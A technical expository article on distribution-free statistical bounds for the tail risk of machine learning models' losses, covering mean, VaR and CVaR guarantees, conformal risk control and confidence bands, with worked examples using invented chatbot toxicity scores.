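# Distribution-free control of tail risk: finite-sample bounds on quantiles, CVaR and other measures of a model's loss distribution

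## Loss distributions, calibration samples and measures of tail risk

Distribution-free control of tail risk is a set of statistical methods for limiting how bad the worst share of a machine learning model's outputs can be. A developer scores some of the model's outputs, usually a few hundred or a few thousand, and uses the scores to compute a limit that is valid whatever the shape of their underlying distribution. The methods suit systems whose average performance hides serious failures, such as a chatbot that is harmless in nearly every answer but vicious in a few, or a program that outlines tumours well in most scans but misses one entirely in some others. They grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s to attach guaranteed error rates to a model's predictions, and they take their measures of risk from finance.

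### A sample of twenty scores

A loss is a number that measures how bad one output is on one input, and a higher loss is worse. It might be the fraction of tumour pixels that the tumour program missed, or the toxicity rating of a chatbot's reply. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats human annotators' ratings as the true loss and uses a scoring model in their place where no human rating is available.

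Inputs are random, so the loss is a random variable X. Its cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x), is the probability that the loss is at most x. F is unknown, but a developer can collect a calibration sample of n losses measured on data not used to train the model.

Suppose that a chatbot answers 20 prompts and that raters score each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely toxic). These invented scores, from lowest to highest, are:

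0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60, 0.90

Statisticians call the sorted values order statistics and write them X₍₁₎ to X₍₂₀₎. The values add up to 2.60, so the mean loss is 2.60 / 20 = 0.13.

The quantile function F⁻¹(p) is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least p. The empirical CDF estimates F from a sample as the fraction of scores at or below x. Eighteen of the 20 scores are at or below 0.20, and 18/20 = 0.9, so the empirical 0.9-quantile is 0.20. In finance, this quantile is called the value-at-risk (VaR) at level 0.9.

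Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level β is the mean loss over the worst 1−β share of cases. At β = 0.9 that share is 10 percent, which here means two answers, and the CVaR is (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75. If the worst answer's loss had been 1.00 instead of 0.90, the mean would have risen slightly to 0.135 and the CVaR to 0.80, while the 0.9-quantile would not have changed.

When the worst share is not a whole number of samples, the last sample is counted fractionally. At β = 0.92, the worst 8 percent of 20 answers is 1.6 answers, so the loss of 0.90 counts in full and the loss of 0.60 has weight 0.6, which gives a CVaR of (0.90 + 0.6 × 0.60) / 1.6 ≈ 0.79. CVaR came from finance, where *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) introduced a way to choose investment portfolios that minimise it and noted that the method would also work outside finance.

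### Weighted averages of quantiles

The mean, VaR and CVaR all belong to one family. A distortion risk measure is a weighted average of the quantiles of the loss:

R(F) = ∫₀¹ ψ(p) F⁻¹(p) dp

The weighting function ψ is never negative and integrates to 1. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) calls the same objects quantile-based risk measures and lists the weights for four of them. The last column below shows the result of applying each to the 20 scores.

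| Measure | Weight ψ(p) | Value for the 20 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 at every p | 0.13 |
| VaR at level β | all the weight at the single point p = β (a Dirac delta) | 0.20 (β = 0.9) |
| CVaR at level β | 1/(1−β) for p ≥ β, and 0 below | 0.75 (β = 0.9) |
| Interval of VaR levels from β₁ to β₂ | 1/(β₂−β₁) between the two levels, and 0 elsewhere | 0.32 (0.8 to 0.95) |

The interval measure averages the quantiles between two levels. Snell and colleagues propose it for cases where the exact threshold for outliers is unknown. In the sample, the quantiles at levels from 0.8 to 0.95 are the 17th, 18th and 19th scores, equally weighted, so the interval measure is (0.15 + 0.20 + 0.60) / 3, or about 0.32.

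On a sample, every such measure is a weighted sum of the order statistics, called an L-statistic. The weight on the i-th smallest score is the area under ψ between (i−1)/n and i/n. For the 0.9-CVaR of 20 scores, the weights are zero for the 18 smallest scores and one half for each of the two largest. Chen and colleagues use ψ for the accumulated weight up to p, while Snell and colleagues use it for the weight at p, but the measures are the same.

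If every quantile of one distribution is at least as large as the matching quantile of another, then every measure in the family is at least as large too, because ψ is never negative. An upper bound on the whole quantile function therefore gives an upper bound on the mean, the CVaR and every other measure in the family. This is why many of the proofs use a confidence band, a curve that with high probability lies below the true CDF at all points simultaneously.

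### From an estimate to a guarantee

The values 0.13, 0.20 and 0.75 are estimates. Another 20 prompts would give different values, and a sample this small can easily miss all of the worst cases. If a chatbot gives a catastrophic answer to one prompt in a hundred, a test on 20 independent prompts will produce no catastrophic answers about 82 percent of the time. The developer therefore needs a figure that accounts for sampling variation, and the literature describes two ways to do this.

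A high-probability guarantee has the form P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1−δ, where R is the true risk of the deployed system (the mean, CVaR or another measure of its loss), α is the limit the user chose, and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) suggests 10 percent as a typical value for δ. The probability is over the random draw of the calibration sample. The true risk already accounts for all future inputs, so it is fixed once the developer has drawn the sample and set up the system, and δ caps the share of calibration samples that lead to a system whose risk exceeds α.

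An on-average guarantee has the form E[L] ≤ α, where L is the loss on the next case. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) takes this expectation over both the calibration sample and the new case, so the guarantee has no separate failure probability δ. A procedure would satisfy the guarantee at α = 0.1 even if half of all calibration samples produced a system with risk 0.05 and the other half produced one with risk 0.15.

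The tumour experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows the effect of that allowance. They calibrated on 1,000 images with α = 0.1 and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The average risk was 0.0987, just below the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the risk exceeded 0.1 in more than 40 percent of the splits. Part of that spread is measurement noise, since each split left only 781 images for checking the risk, but a high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.1 would have let the true risk exceed the limit much less often.

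Both on-average and high-probability guarantees exist for tail measures. An on-average guarantee for a quantile is easy to get, because "the β-quantile of the next loss is at most α" means the same as "the next loss exceeds α with probability at most 1−β", which is a statement about the mean of a yes-or-no loss. For CVaR, Angelopoulos and colleagues left the on-average question open. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) has since reported experiments in which its method kept the on-average risk under α for several measures. Its main theorem, unusually, is a high-probability statement about the risk on a finite batch of future cases rather than on the whole population, so both the batch and the calibration sample are random.

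### Choosing a setting by bounding its risk

Usually the developer also has to choose a setting λ, such as the threshold of a filter, the size of a set of predictions, or one of several prompts, and wants a value whose risk is provably at most α. In Chen and colleagues' example, a language model writes several answers to each prompt and a filter keeps those whose machine toxicity score is below λ. The loss for that prompt is the worst human rating among the answers kept, or 0 if the filter keeps none and the model declines to respond. For each λ, the developer computes an upper confidence bound on the risk from the calibration prompts, then takes the largest λ for which the bound is at most α there and at every stricter setting. The developer takes the largest because a filter that blocks everything has no risk but is useless. Shi and colleagues make the same point about a program that detects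 every tumour by marking every pixel as tumour, which gives the doctor no information.

Earlier work did all this for the expected loss only. The simplest tool is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent losses between 0 and 1 with sample mean X̄, the true mean is, with probability at least 1−δ, no greater than

X̄ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With the 20 toxicity scores and δ = 0.1, the added margin is 0.24, so the bound on the mean is 0.37, nearly three times the estimate. With 2,000 scores, the margin would be 0.024. Bates and colleagues present this bound only as an illustration. Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on how much the losses vary. For losses with a known maximum, they recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that takes this variation into account.

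A bound for one fixed λ does not by itself justify choosing λ after looking at the data, because the developer who tries many settings may pick the one whose bound happened to be too low. Bates and colleagues get round this with monotone losses, meaning losses that can only fall as λ becomes more cautious. Consider the setting at which the true risk equals α exactly. The procedure can end up with a riskier setting only if the bound came out below α at that one point, where the truth is α, and the bound is wrong there with probability at most δ. One point carries the whole argument, so there is nothing to correct for. (They number λ the other way round from Chen and colleagues, with larger values more cautious.)

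When losses are not monotone, a developer can correct for the number of candidates. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each candidate λ, the null hypothesis that its risk is above α. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, runs each of N tests at level δ/N instead of δ. For 100 candidates, 1,000 samples and δ = 0.1, it widens Hoeffding's margin from 0.034 to 0.059. A developer who can rank the candidates from safest to riskiest before seeing the calibration data can avoid this wider margin by testing them in that order, each at the full δ, and stopping at the first failure. Either way, the developer may then pick any candidate that passed, for instance the one that scores best on another metric computed on the same data.

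On-average control of the expected loss needs a smaller allowance. The rule in *Conformal Risk Control* assigns the unseen case the maximum possible loss B, averages it with the n calibration losses, and compares the result, (n·X̄ + B) / (n+1), with α. For the 20 scores, with B = 1, this is 3.60 / 21 = 0.17, against 0.37 from Hoeffding's bound. The rule depends heavily on monotone losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a non-monotone loss for which the expected loss at the chosen λ comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever the value of α. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that if the developer picks from a finite grid of m settings, the excess over α is of order √(log m / n), which is small when the calibration sample is large enough.

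### What the draws must satisfy

Distribution-free results still rely on assumptions about how the data are drawn. The high-probability results assume that the calibration losses and the future losses are independent draws from the same distribution. On-average results need only exchangeable draws, meaning that reordering the n+1 cases does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Prompts drawn at random without replacement from a fixed pool are exchangeable but not independent.

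The assumption applies to the calibration and deployment data, not the training data. Bates and colleagues note that the guarantee holds even if the model was trained on data from an entirely different distribution. A poor model only leads to a more cautious λ. Chen and colleagues likewise allow any amount of disagreement between their machine toxicity scores and the human ratings, because the calibration step uses the human ratings.

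With a language model, the draw is a prompt from some population of prompts, together with the randomness of the model's sampling and of the raters' judgement. The guarantee applies to that population. Fifty near-copies of one user's question carry much less information than fifty separate draws, and a user who hunts for prompts that make the model misbehave is sampling from a different population. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the distribution shifts, the expected loss under their rule exceeds α by at most an amount that grows with the statistical distance between the calibration cases and the new one. Someone who knows how the distribution of inputs has shifted can restore the guarantee by reweighting the calibration losses to match.

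## What bounds on the mean, a quantile and CVaR each say about rare severe failures

Each of these procedures gives an upper bound α on the mean loss, a quantile or the CVaR. The number of severe failures the bound allows follows from the definitions alone, and it differs a good deal between the three measures. The deductions below assume that losses are never negative and that the bound holds, which a high-probability guarantee ensures only with probability 1−δ.

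### From a bound to a failure rate

Let s be the loss at which an output counts as a severe failure. If a share p of outputs have a loss of at least s, those outputs alone add at least p × s to the mean, and the others cannot take anything away. A mean of at most α therefore implies

P(loss ≥ s) ≤ α/s

If a model's loss is never negative and its mean is at most α, Markov's inequality says that the probability of a loss of s or more is at most α/s, for any s ≥ α. No tighter bound is possible from the mean alone, because, as *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010) shows, a distribution with only two values, 0 and s, reaches the limit exactly. A system with this distribution fails severely in a share α/s of cases and has zero loss in the rest.

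If the VaR at level β is at most α, then losses exceed α in at most a share 1−β of cases, but the bound does not limit how large those losses are. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, compare two portfolios worth 1,000 euros each. Both have a VaR of 100 euros, but in the worst 5 percent of cases the first always loses 100 euros, while the second loses anything from 100 euros to an arbitrarily large sum.

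If the CVaR at level β is at most α, then for every s above α

P(loss ≥ s) ≤ (1−β)α/s

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let p = P(loss ≥ s). If p were 1−β or more, the worst 1−β share of cases would all have losses of at least s, and the CVaR would exceed α. So p is below 1−β.
2. The worst 1−β share therefore includes every case with a loss of at least s. The other cases in it have losses of at least 0, so the CVaR is at least p × s/(1−β).
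3. The CVaR is at most α, so p ≤ (1−β)α/s.

The two-value distribution reaches this limit too.

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, a severe failure scores 1, and a developer has three bounds: a mean of at most 0.05, a VaR at level 0.95 of at most 0.1, and a CVaR at level 0.95 of at most 0.3. The table shows the largest share of outputs that could reach a given loss under each bound alone.

| Loss of at least | Mean ≤ 0.05 | VaR ≤ 0.1 | CVaR ≤ 0.3 |
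|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.5% |

In a million outputs, the bounds on the mean and the quantile each allow up to 50,000 severe failures, while the CVaR bound allows up to 15,000. For milder failures, the CVaR bound is the weakest of the three. If every output has a loss of 0.3, the CVaR is also 0.3, which meets the bound, so the bound doesn't limit how many outputs reach a loss of 0.2.

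The true rate may be far lower than these worst cases. If losses followed an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, about two outputs in a billion would have a loss of 1 or more, compared with Markov's limit of one in twenty. But a distribution-free method cannot assume that losses are exponentially distributed.

The CVaR bound also limits combinations of bad and very bad outputs. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, use a quantity named the buffered probability of exceedance. At a threshold x, it is the size of the worst share of cases whose average loss is x. It is the inverse of CVaR, in the way that the CDF is the inverse of the quantile function, and it equals

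min over γ < x of E[max(X − γ, 0)] / (x − γ)

The buffered probability is never smaller than the plain probability of reaching x. For non-negative losses, setting γ = 0 gives Markov's limit, and the best γ can only tighten it. The CVaR limit derived above also holds for the buffered probability. In the example, any worst share of outputs whose losses average 0.6 contains at most 2.5 percent of all outputs, whether those losses are all near 0.6 or a mixture of 0.2s and 1s.

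### Two systems with the same mean

Suppose half of system A's outputs score 0.02 and half score 0.08. Suppose also that 46 percent of system B's outputs score 0, 50 percent score 0.02 and 4 percent score 1.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| VaR at level 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| CVaR at level 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Severe failures per million outputs | 0 | 40,000 |

Both systems satisfy the bounds on the mean and the VaR from the example above, but only A satisfies the CVaR bound. B even has the better VaR. Acerbi and colleagues describe the financial counterpart, a seller of protection who earns a little nearly all the time but loses a great deal with a probability below 5 percent. The portfolio's VaR at the 5 percent level is negative, as if it carried no risk.

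Some bounds convert into others. For non-negative losses, as *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) notes,

mean ≤ CVaR ≤ mean/(1−β)

Neither the mean nor the VaR at a given level can exceed the CVaR at that level, so a CVaR bound of α also bounds both by α. A bound on the mean gives a bound on the CVaR at level 0.95 that is 20 times as large. A VaR bound limits neither the mean nor the CVaR unless losses have a known maximum. If that maximum is 1, a bound of 0.1 on the VaR at level 0.95 still allows a CVaR of 1 and a mean of 0.145.

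A bound on CVaR at level 0.95 also holds at every lower level, but the bound it implies at level 0.99 is five times as large. A bound of 0.3 becomes 1.5, which is useless if losses never exceed 1.

A small enough bound on the mean can limit severe failures as much as a CVaR bound does. A mean of at most 0.015 implies a CVaR at level 0.95 of at most 0.3, and either bound limits severe failures to 1.5 percent. But no valid bound can be lower than the true mean, and ordinary small losses raise the mean. Chen and colleagues reject the mean for language models for a related reason, which is that most outputs are normal and harm appears only in the tail. System A has no severe failures, yet the best possible bound on its mean, 0.05, allows a severe failure rate of up to 5 percent. The best possible bound on its CVaR at level 0.95 is 0.08, which allows up to 0.4 percent. At level 0.999 the CVaR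 is still 0.08 and the limit falls to 0.008 percent, but higher levels require a larger calibration sample.

### The case for quantiles

A quantile bound such as "no more than 5 percent of outputs score above 0.1" needs no explanation, whereas most readers have to look up CVaR. But people still misread quantiles. Acerbi and colleagues complain that practitioners often define VaR as the largest loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, when it is the smallest.

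A developer can also use a quantile bound to limit severe failures directly, by setting α just below the severity that matters. If the VaR at level 0.999 is at most 0.9, then at most one output in a thousand scores above 0.9. This is the most direct of the three guarantees when a single threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable outputs. CVaR is more useful when failures above the threshold vary in severity, or when the right threshold is unknown.

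The other argument for quantiles is robustness to outliers. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) considers replacing a small share ε of a distribution with a single value κ. The mean becomes (1−ε) times the old mean plus εκ, so a large enough κ can change it by any amount, however small ε is. The same is true of CVaR, while quantiles are much less sensitive. A maximum loss limits these changes. If the maximum is 1 and raters wrongly mark one output in a thousand as a severe failure, the mean rises by at most 0.001 and the CVaR at level 0.95 by at most 0.02. System B's 0.95-quantile would not change.

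Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, doubt that this kind of robustness matters much in finance and insurance. Very large losses there are real events, and insurers may well record large claims more accurately than small ones. The objection applies at least as strongly to safety testing, which aims to find rare terrible outputs. Raters make mistakes, but a developer can recheck the few highest scores by hand.

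The robustness argument can even reverse when someone optimises against the measure. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2018) studies investors who choose a position to minimise a risk measure under a slightly wrong model of the market. In many simple problems, positions that minimise VaR are fragile, while positions that minimise expected shortfall, the usual name for CVaR in finance, generally are not. A developer who tunes a filter to just meet a VaR limit faces a similar problem. Suppose that 4.9 percent of outputs score 1 after tuning and the rest score 0. The VaR at level 0.95 is 0, but it jumps to 1 if the rate in deployment is 5.1 percent. The CVaR at the same level rises only from 0.98 to 1, so a developer using it would have seen the risk before deployment.

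Another advantage of quantiles is that they are elicitable. A quantity is elicitable if its true value minimises the average of some scoring rule, so that one can rank competing estimates by their average score on new data. Squared error is such a rule for the mean, and a weighted absolute error is one for a quantile. No such rule exists for CVaR on its own. Emmer and colleagues consider this manageable, since one can estimate the quantile first and then the CVaR given that quantile. To check CVaR estimates against later data, they suggest testing four quantiles instead. They still conclude that CVaR is a good risk measure.

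### Severity and coherence

Besides reflecting severity, CVaR behaves sensibly when losses are added together, which VaR does not. Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions for a reasonable risk measure in the late 1990s and called measures that meet them coherent. In terms of losses, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one system's loss is never above another's, its risk is not above the other's either.
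- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Translation invariance: adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of a sum of two losses is at most the sum of their risks.

VaR fails the last condition. Acerbi and colleagues give an example with two bonds that never default together. Each pays 70 with probability 3 percent, 90 with probability 2 percent, and 100 otherwise. They measure losses from each bond's average value, 98.9. The VaR at the 5 percent level is 8.9 for each bond alone but 27.8 for the pair, which is more than the two bonds' total of 17.8. (At a jump in the distribution they take the higher of two possible quantiles. Taking the lower one would widen the gap.) The expected shortfall is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair, which is less than the two bonds' total of 41.8.

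The failure can occur even without the condition that the bonds never default together. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* gives a counterexample with two independent, continuously distributed losses, and notes that a firm could have an incentive to split in two because the parts would together report less risk.

The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose that 4 percent of answers are toxic, a different 4 percent reveal private data, and each fault scores 1. The VaR at level 0.95 is 0 for toxicity and 0 for privacy, but 1 for the total, because 8 percent of answers have a fault. The two CVaRs are 0.8 each, and the CVaR of the total is 1, which is less than their sum of 1.6. A developer can therefore bound the CVaR of each kind of harm separately and add the bounds to get one for the total. Quantile bounds can also be added if the developer adds the shares of answers they exclude. Here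 each bound excludes 5 percent, so at least 90 percent of answers have neither fault.

Subadditivity follows easily from a second definition of CVaR. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that CVaR is the highest mean loss that can result from reweighting the population when no case gets more than 1/(1−β) times its original weight. At β = 0.95, the mean is highest when the worst 5 percent of cases get 20 times their weight and the rest get none. The reweighting that maximises the mean of a sum of two losses is also permitted for each loss separately, so under it neither loss has a mean above its own CVaR. The CVaR of the sum therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two CVaRs.

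When the loss distribution has jumps, as it does when raters use a short scale, CVaR is coherent only if it is defined carefully. The obvious definition, the mean loss among cases at or above the quantile, can include more than the worst 1−β share if many cases tie. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that this version can fail subadditivity, whereas the version that gives tied cases partial weight, so that exactly the worst 1−β share is counted, is always coherent. The paper also proves that the second version changes continuously with the level. VaR can jump. For system B, for example, it is 0.02 at level 0.96 and 1 at any higher level.

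### One case, one group, many uses

All of these bounds describe a population of outputs, not any particular output. A chatbot with a 1.5 percent chance of a severe failure on every prompt has the same loss distribution as one that always fails severely on 1.5 percent of prompts and never on the others, so every bound in this family is the same for both. But a user who asks the second chatbot one of those prompts is certain to get a severe failure.

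An on-average guarantee does not close this gap, even though it is stated for "the next case". It averages over the random draw of that case, so it need not hold for a particular person who has asked a particular question. Löhr and colleagues motivate their work with a treatment policy that should protect each patient from the worst outcomes, but they define CVaR over patients and outcomes pooled together.

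Bounds on the mean and CVaR give some protection to groups that nobody has identified. If the overall mean loss is at most α, a group that makes up a share g of the population has a mean loss of at most α/g. A CVaR bound protects such groups better. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of a given size, so if the CVaR at level 0.95 is at most 0.3, every group with at least 5 percent of the population has a mean loss of at most 0.3.

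The three bounds in the example protect smaller groups less. Without violating any of them, a group with 2 percent of the population could have a mean loss of 0.75, and a group with 1 percent could receive only severe failures. *Just Train Twice* (2021), on training classifiers that work for every group, therefore relies on CVaR as a limit on the worst group's loss only when the CVaR level matches the size of the smallest group. A developer who can identify the groups in advance can bound each group's loss directly.

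Scale is a separate problem because a 1.5 percent limit on the rate of severe failures allows 150,000 of them a day in a system that produces ten million outputs a day. A person who receives 100 outputs, each with an independent 1.5 percent chance of failing severely, has a 78 percent chance of getting at least one severe failure. For a CVaR bound to limit severe failures to one per million outputs, (1−β)α must be at most one in a million, so α can be at most 0.00002 at level 0.95 or 0.001 at level 0.999.

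The mean is the relevant measure for expected total harm, since the expected sum of N losses is N times the mean. But the damage may be much greater than that sum if a chatbot gives the same wrong dosage to thousands of people, or if many small falsehoods together change what a community believes.

Finally, a bound on the score covers only the harms that the score measures. A toxicity rating, for example, will miss a dangerous error in a polite answer. Chen and colleagues note that the same sentence might be very toxic in a workplace and acceptable in historical research, so a score that ignores context can be too high or too low. They give refusals a loss of 0, which is reasonable for toxicity but counts refusing to help someone in an emergency as a perfect outcome.

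Averaging ratings can also hide severe failures. Chen and colleagues describe a dataset of two million online comments, each with toxicity labels from up to ten annotators, which a developer can average into a single score. If one annotator in ten recognises a coded threat and gives it a 1 while the other nine give it a 0, the comment's loss is 0.1, which is within the VaR limit in the example. A scale with a maximum, which CVaR bounds require, can also hide differences in severity, because if an insult already scores 1, instructions for poisoning someone cannot score any higher.

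## Proofs by confidence bands on the whole loss distribution

So far we have assumed a valid bound on the mean, a quantile or the CVaR. Quantile Risk Control, a method that Snell and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2023, produces all of these bounds from one calculation. The developer computes a confidence band for the loss distribution that holds with probability at least 1−δ, then calculates the mean, VaR or CVaR as if the band were the loss distribution. Each result is an upper bound on the true value of that measure.

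The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a type of band, meaning a rule that assigns a height bᵢ to each rank i from 1 to n and leaves one number, the critical value, still to fix.
2. Compute the critical value so that, with probability at least 1−δ, F(X₍ᵢ₎) is at least bᵢ for every i at once.
3. Draw a staircase that rises to height bᵢ at the i-th smallest calibration loss.
4. Compute the risk measure on the staircase.

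The first two steps depend only on n and δ, so a developer can finish them before collecting a single loss.

### A curve below the CDF gives upper bounds

Suppose a curve G lies at or below F everywhere. For any level p, let x be G⁻¹(p), the point where G first reaches p. Then F(x) ≥ G(x) ≥ p. Since F⁻¹(p) is the smallest point at which F reaches p, F⁻¹(p) ≤ x. Every quantile of F is therefore at most the matching quantile of G, and since the weights ψ are never negative, R(F) ≤ R(G) for every distortion risk measure.

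A curve that rises later places more probability on large losses. With probability at least 1−δ the curve lies below F, and whenever it does, the inequalities hold for every measure in the family at once.

Kevin Dowd showed in 2010 how to get confidence intervals for any such measure from an estimate of the CDF. Snell and colleagues point out that he did not provide a way to bound the CDF from a finite sample. They took a method for this from the older literature on goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether a sample could have come from a given distribution.

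### Why the heights do not depend on the loss distribution

F(X) is the share of the population whose loss is at most X, or in other words the rank of a case within the population. A case drawn at random is equally likely to have any rank, so F(X) has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For a continuous, strictly increasing F the proof is one line:

P(F(X) ≤ p) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p

Applying F keeps the losses in order, so F(X₍₁₎), …, F(X₍ₙ₎) behave exactly like n uniform random numbers sorted from smallest to largest. Call these U₍₁₎ to U₍ₙ₎. The i-th smallest is at most u when at least i of the n numbers are at most u, which happens with probability

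P(U₍ᵢ₎ ≤ u) = Σₖ₌ᵢⁿ C(n,k) uᵏ (1−u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is the CDF of the Beta(i, n−i+1) distribution. Its mean is i/(n+1) and its variance is i(n−i+1)/((n+1)²(n+2)), and neither depends on F. For the 20 toxicity scores, U₍₁₀₎ has mean 0.48 and standard deviation 0.11, while U₍₂₀₎ has mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.05. Even a developer who knows nothing about the chatbot can calculate the probability that the highest of 20 scores lies below the 0.8-quantile. All 20 scores must lie below it, which has probability 0.8²⁰, or 1.2 percent.

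Toxicity ratings on a short scale have ties, so F(X) is not uniform. Snell and colleagues handle this by starting from a uniform U. F⁻¹(U) has the same distribution as the loss, and F(F⁻¹(U)) is never less than U. So F(X₍ᵢ₎) is at least as large as a sorted uniform number, and the same heights remain valid but become conservative. For example, if half of a chatbot's answers score exactly 0, then F(0) is at least 0.5, while the uniform number behind an observed 0 may be anything up to 0.5.

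The remaining task is to find heights bᵢ for which P(U₍ᵢ₎ ≥ bᵢ for all i) is at least 1−δ. Many sets of heights satisfy this, and they differ in how they divide the allowed failure probability δ among the ranks.

### Bands of constant width

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that the probability of a gap larger than any given size between the empirical CDF and the true one falls exponentially as n grows, but they left a constant in the inequality unspecified. Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990. For δ up to 1/2, the one-sided version states that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true CDF is nowhere more than

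ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

below the empirical CDF. The heights are therefore bᵢ = i/n − ε, or 0 where that is negative. The allowance ε is the same as Hoeffding's margin for the mean, although here it covers the whole curve.

*A short proof of the Dvoretzky--Kiefer--Wolfowitz--Massart inequality* (2024) reaches the result through the quantity

M(t) = (1 + λ/F(t))^(number of losses ≤ t) / (1+λ)ⁿ

for a constant λ ≥ 0. Each loss is at most t with probability F(t), so the average of M(t) is exactly 1 at every t. Read from the largest t downwards, M is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present one. By Doob's maximal inequality, such a process, if it is never negative and has mean 1, has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. A technical last step converts this into a limit on the gap between the two CDFs.

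The DKW inequality, as statisticians abbreviate it, is tight for large samples but cautious for small ones, as *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) notes in its work on comparing tuned models. The exact probability that the largest gap exceeds x has been known since the 1940s and 1950s. van Mulbregt (2018), in *Computing the Cumulative Distribution Function and Quantiles of the One-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov Statistic*, gives it as

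x · Σⱼ C(n,j) (x + j/n)ʲ⁻¹ (1 − x − j/n)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with j running from 0 to ⌊n(1−x)⌋

Setting this equal to δ and solving for x gives the Kolmogorov-Smirnov band. For n = 20 and δ = 0.1, its margin is 0.232, compared with 0.240 from DKW. Computing the formula directly can fail because the binomial coefficients overflow ordinary floating-point numbers near n = 1,028, and the powers can be small enough to round to zero. Van Mulbregt found that the version of the Python library SciPy he examined lost accuracy for these reasons, and he supplied replacement algorithms.

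Constant-width bands are simple and have uses outside machine learning. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the DKW inequality to bound quantiles and CVaR from simulations of random systems. However, the variance of the empirical CDF at x is F(x)(1−F(x))/n, which is largest at the median and falls towards zero in the tails. A band wide enough for the median is therefore far wider than needed at the highest losses, which matter most for CVaR.

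### One order statistic for one quantile

A developer who wants only the VaR at level β needs just one rank. The method finds the smallest k for which U₍ₖ₎ is at least β with probability at least 1−δ, and reports X₍ₖ₎ as the bound. By the formula for sorted uniform numbers, this is the smallest k for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability β is at least k with probability at most δ.

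With 20 scores, β = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the probability of 18 or more successes is 0.091 and that of 17 or more is above 0.1, so k is 18 and the bound is the 18th score, 0.20. At β = 0.8 the bound is the 19th score, 0.60. None of the scores is a valid bound on the 0.9-quantile, because all 20 fall below it with probability 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, which exceeds δ.

To bound a whole range of quantiles, Snell and colleagues apply the method on a grid of levels and divide δ by the number of grid points. They used 10 grid points for an interval of VaR levels and 50 for the CVaR. Dividing δ this way treats the bounds as if no two ever failed at once, although neighbouring quantile bounds tend to fail together.

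### Berk-Jones bands

In 1979, Robert Berk and Douglas Jones proposed comparing each order statistic with its own distribution. For rank i, let pᵢ be the probability that a Beta(i, n−i+1) variable falls below the observed U₍ᵢ₎. A small pᵢ means that U₍ᵢ₎ is unusually low for its rank. The Berk-Jones statistic is the smallest of p₁ to pₙ, and the critical value c is chosen so that the statistic falls below it with probability δ. The height bᵢ is then the c-quantile of the Beta(i, n−i+1) distribution.

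Every rank therefore has the same chance of failing. For n = 20 and δ = 0.1, c is about 0.012. With the Kolmogorov-Smirnov band, the 14th score has a failure probability of about 3 percent and the highest score only 0.5 percent. Twenty ranks at 1.2 percent each add up to 24 percent, but neighbouring ranks usually fail together, so the chance that at least one fails is 10 percent.

Dividing each rank's deviation by its standard deviation is another obvious repair for the weak tails, but it works badly, as Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013) explain in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*. The extreme order statistics are heavily skewed, so a deviation of many standard deviations is not very rare for them. With 100 samples, the smallest one deviates by about 10 standard deviations or more in 1 percent of cases. A test with a 1 percent error rate therefore needs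 a threshold above 10, and would miss a median 5.8 standard deviations from its expected value. Converting the deviations to probabilities instead puts all ranks on the same scale.

Berk and Jones also defined a simpler approximation to their statistic, because computers at the time could not easily compute the tails of Beta distributions. The approximation came to be called the Berk-Jones statistic, and Art Owen used it in 1995 to construct the first confidence bands of this type. Moscovich and colleagues argue that the approximation is no longer necessary, and the band of Snell and colleagues uses the exact version.

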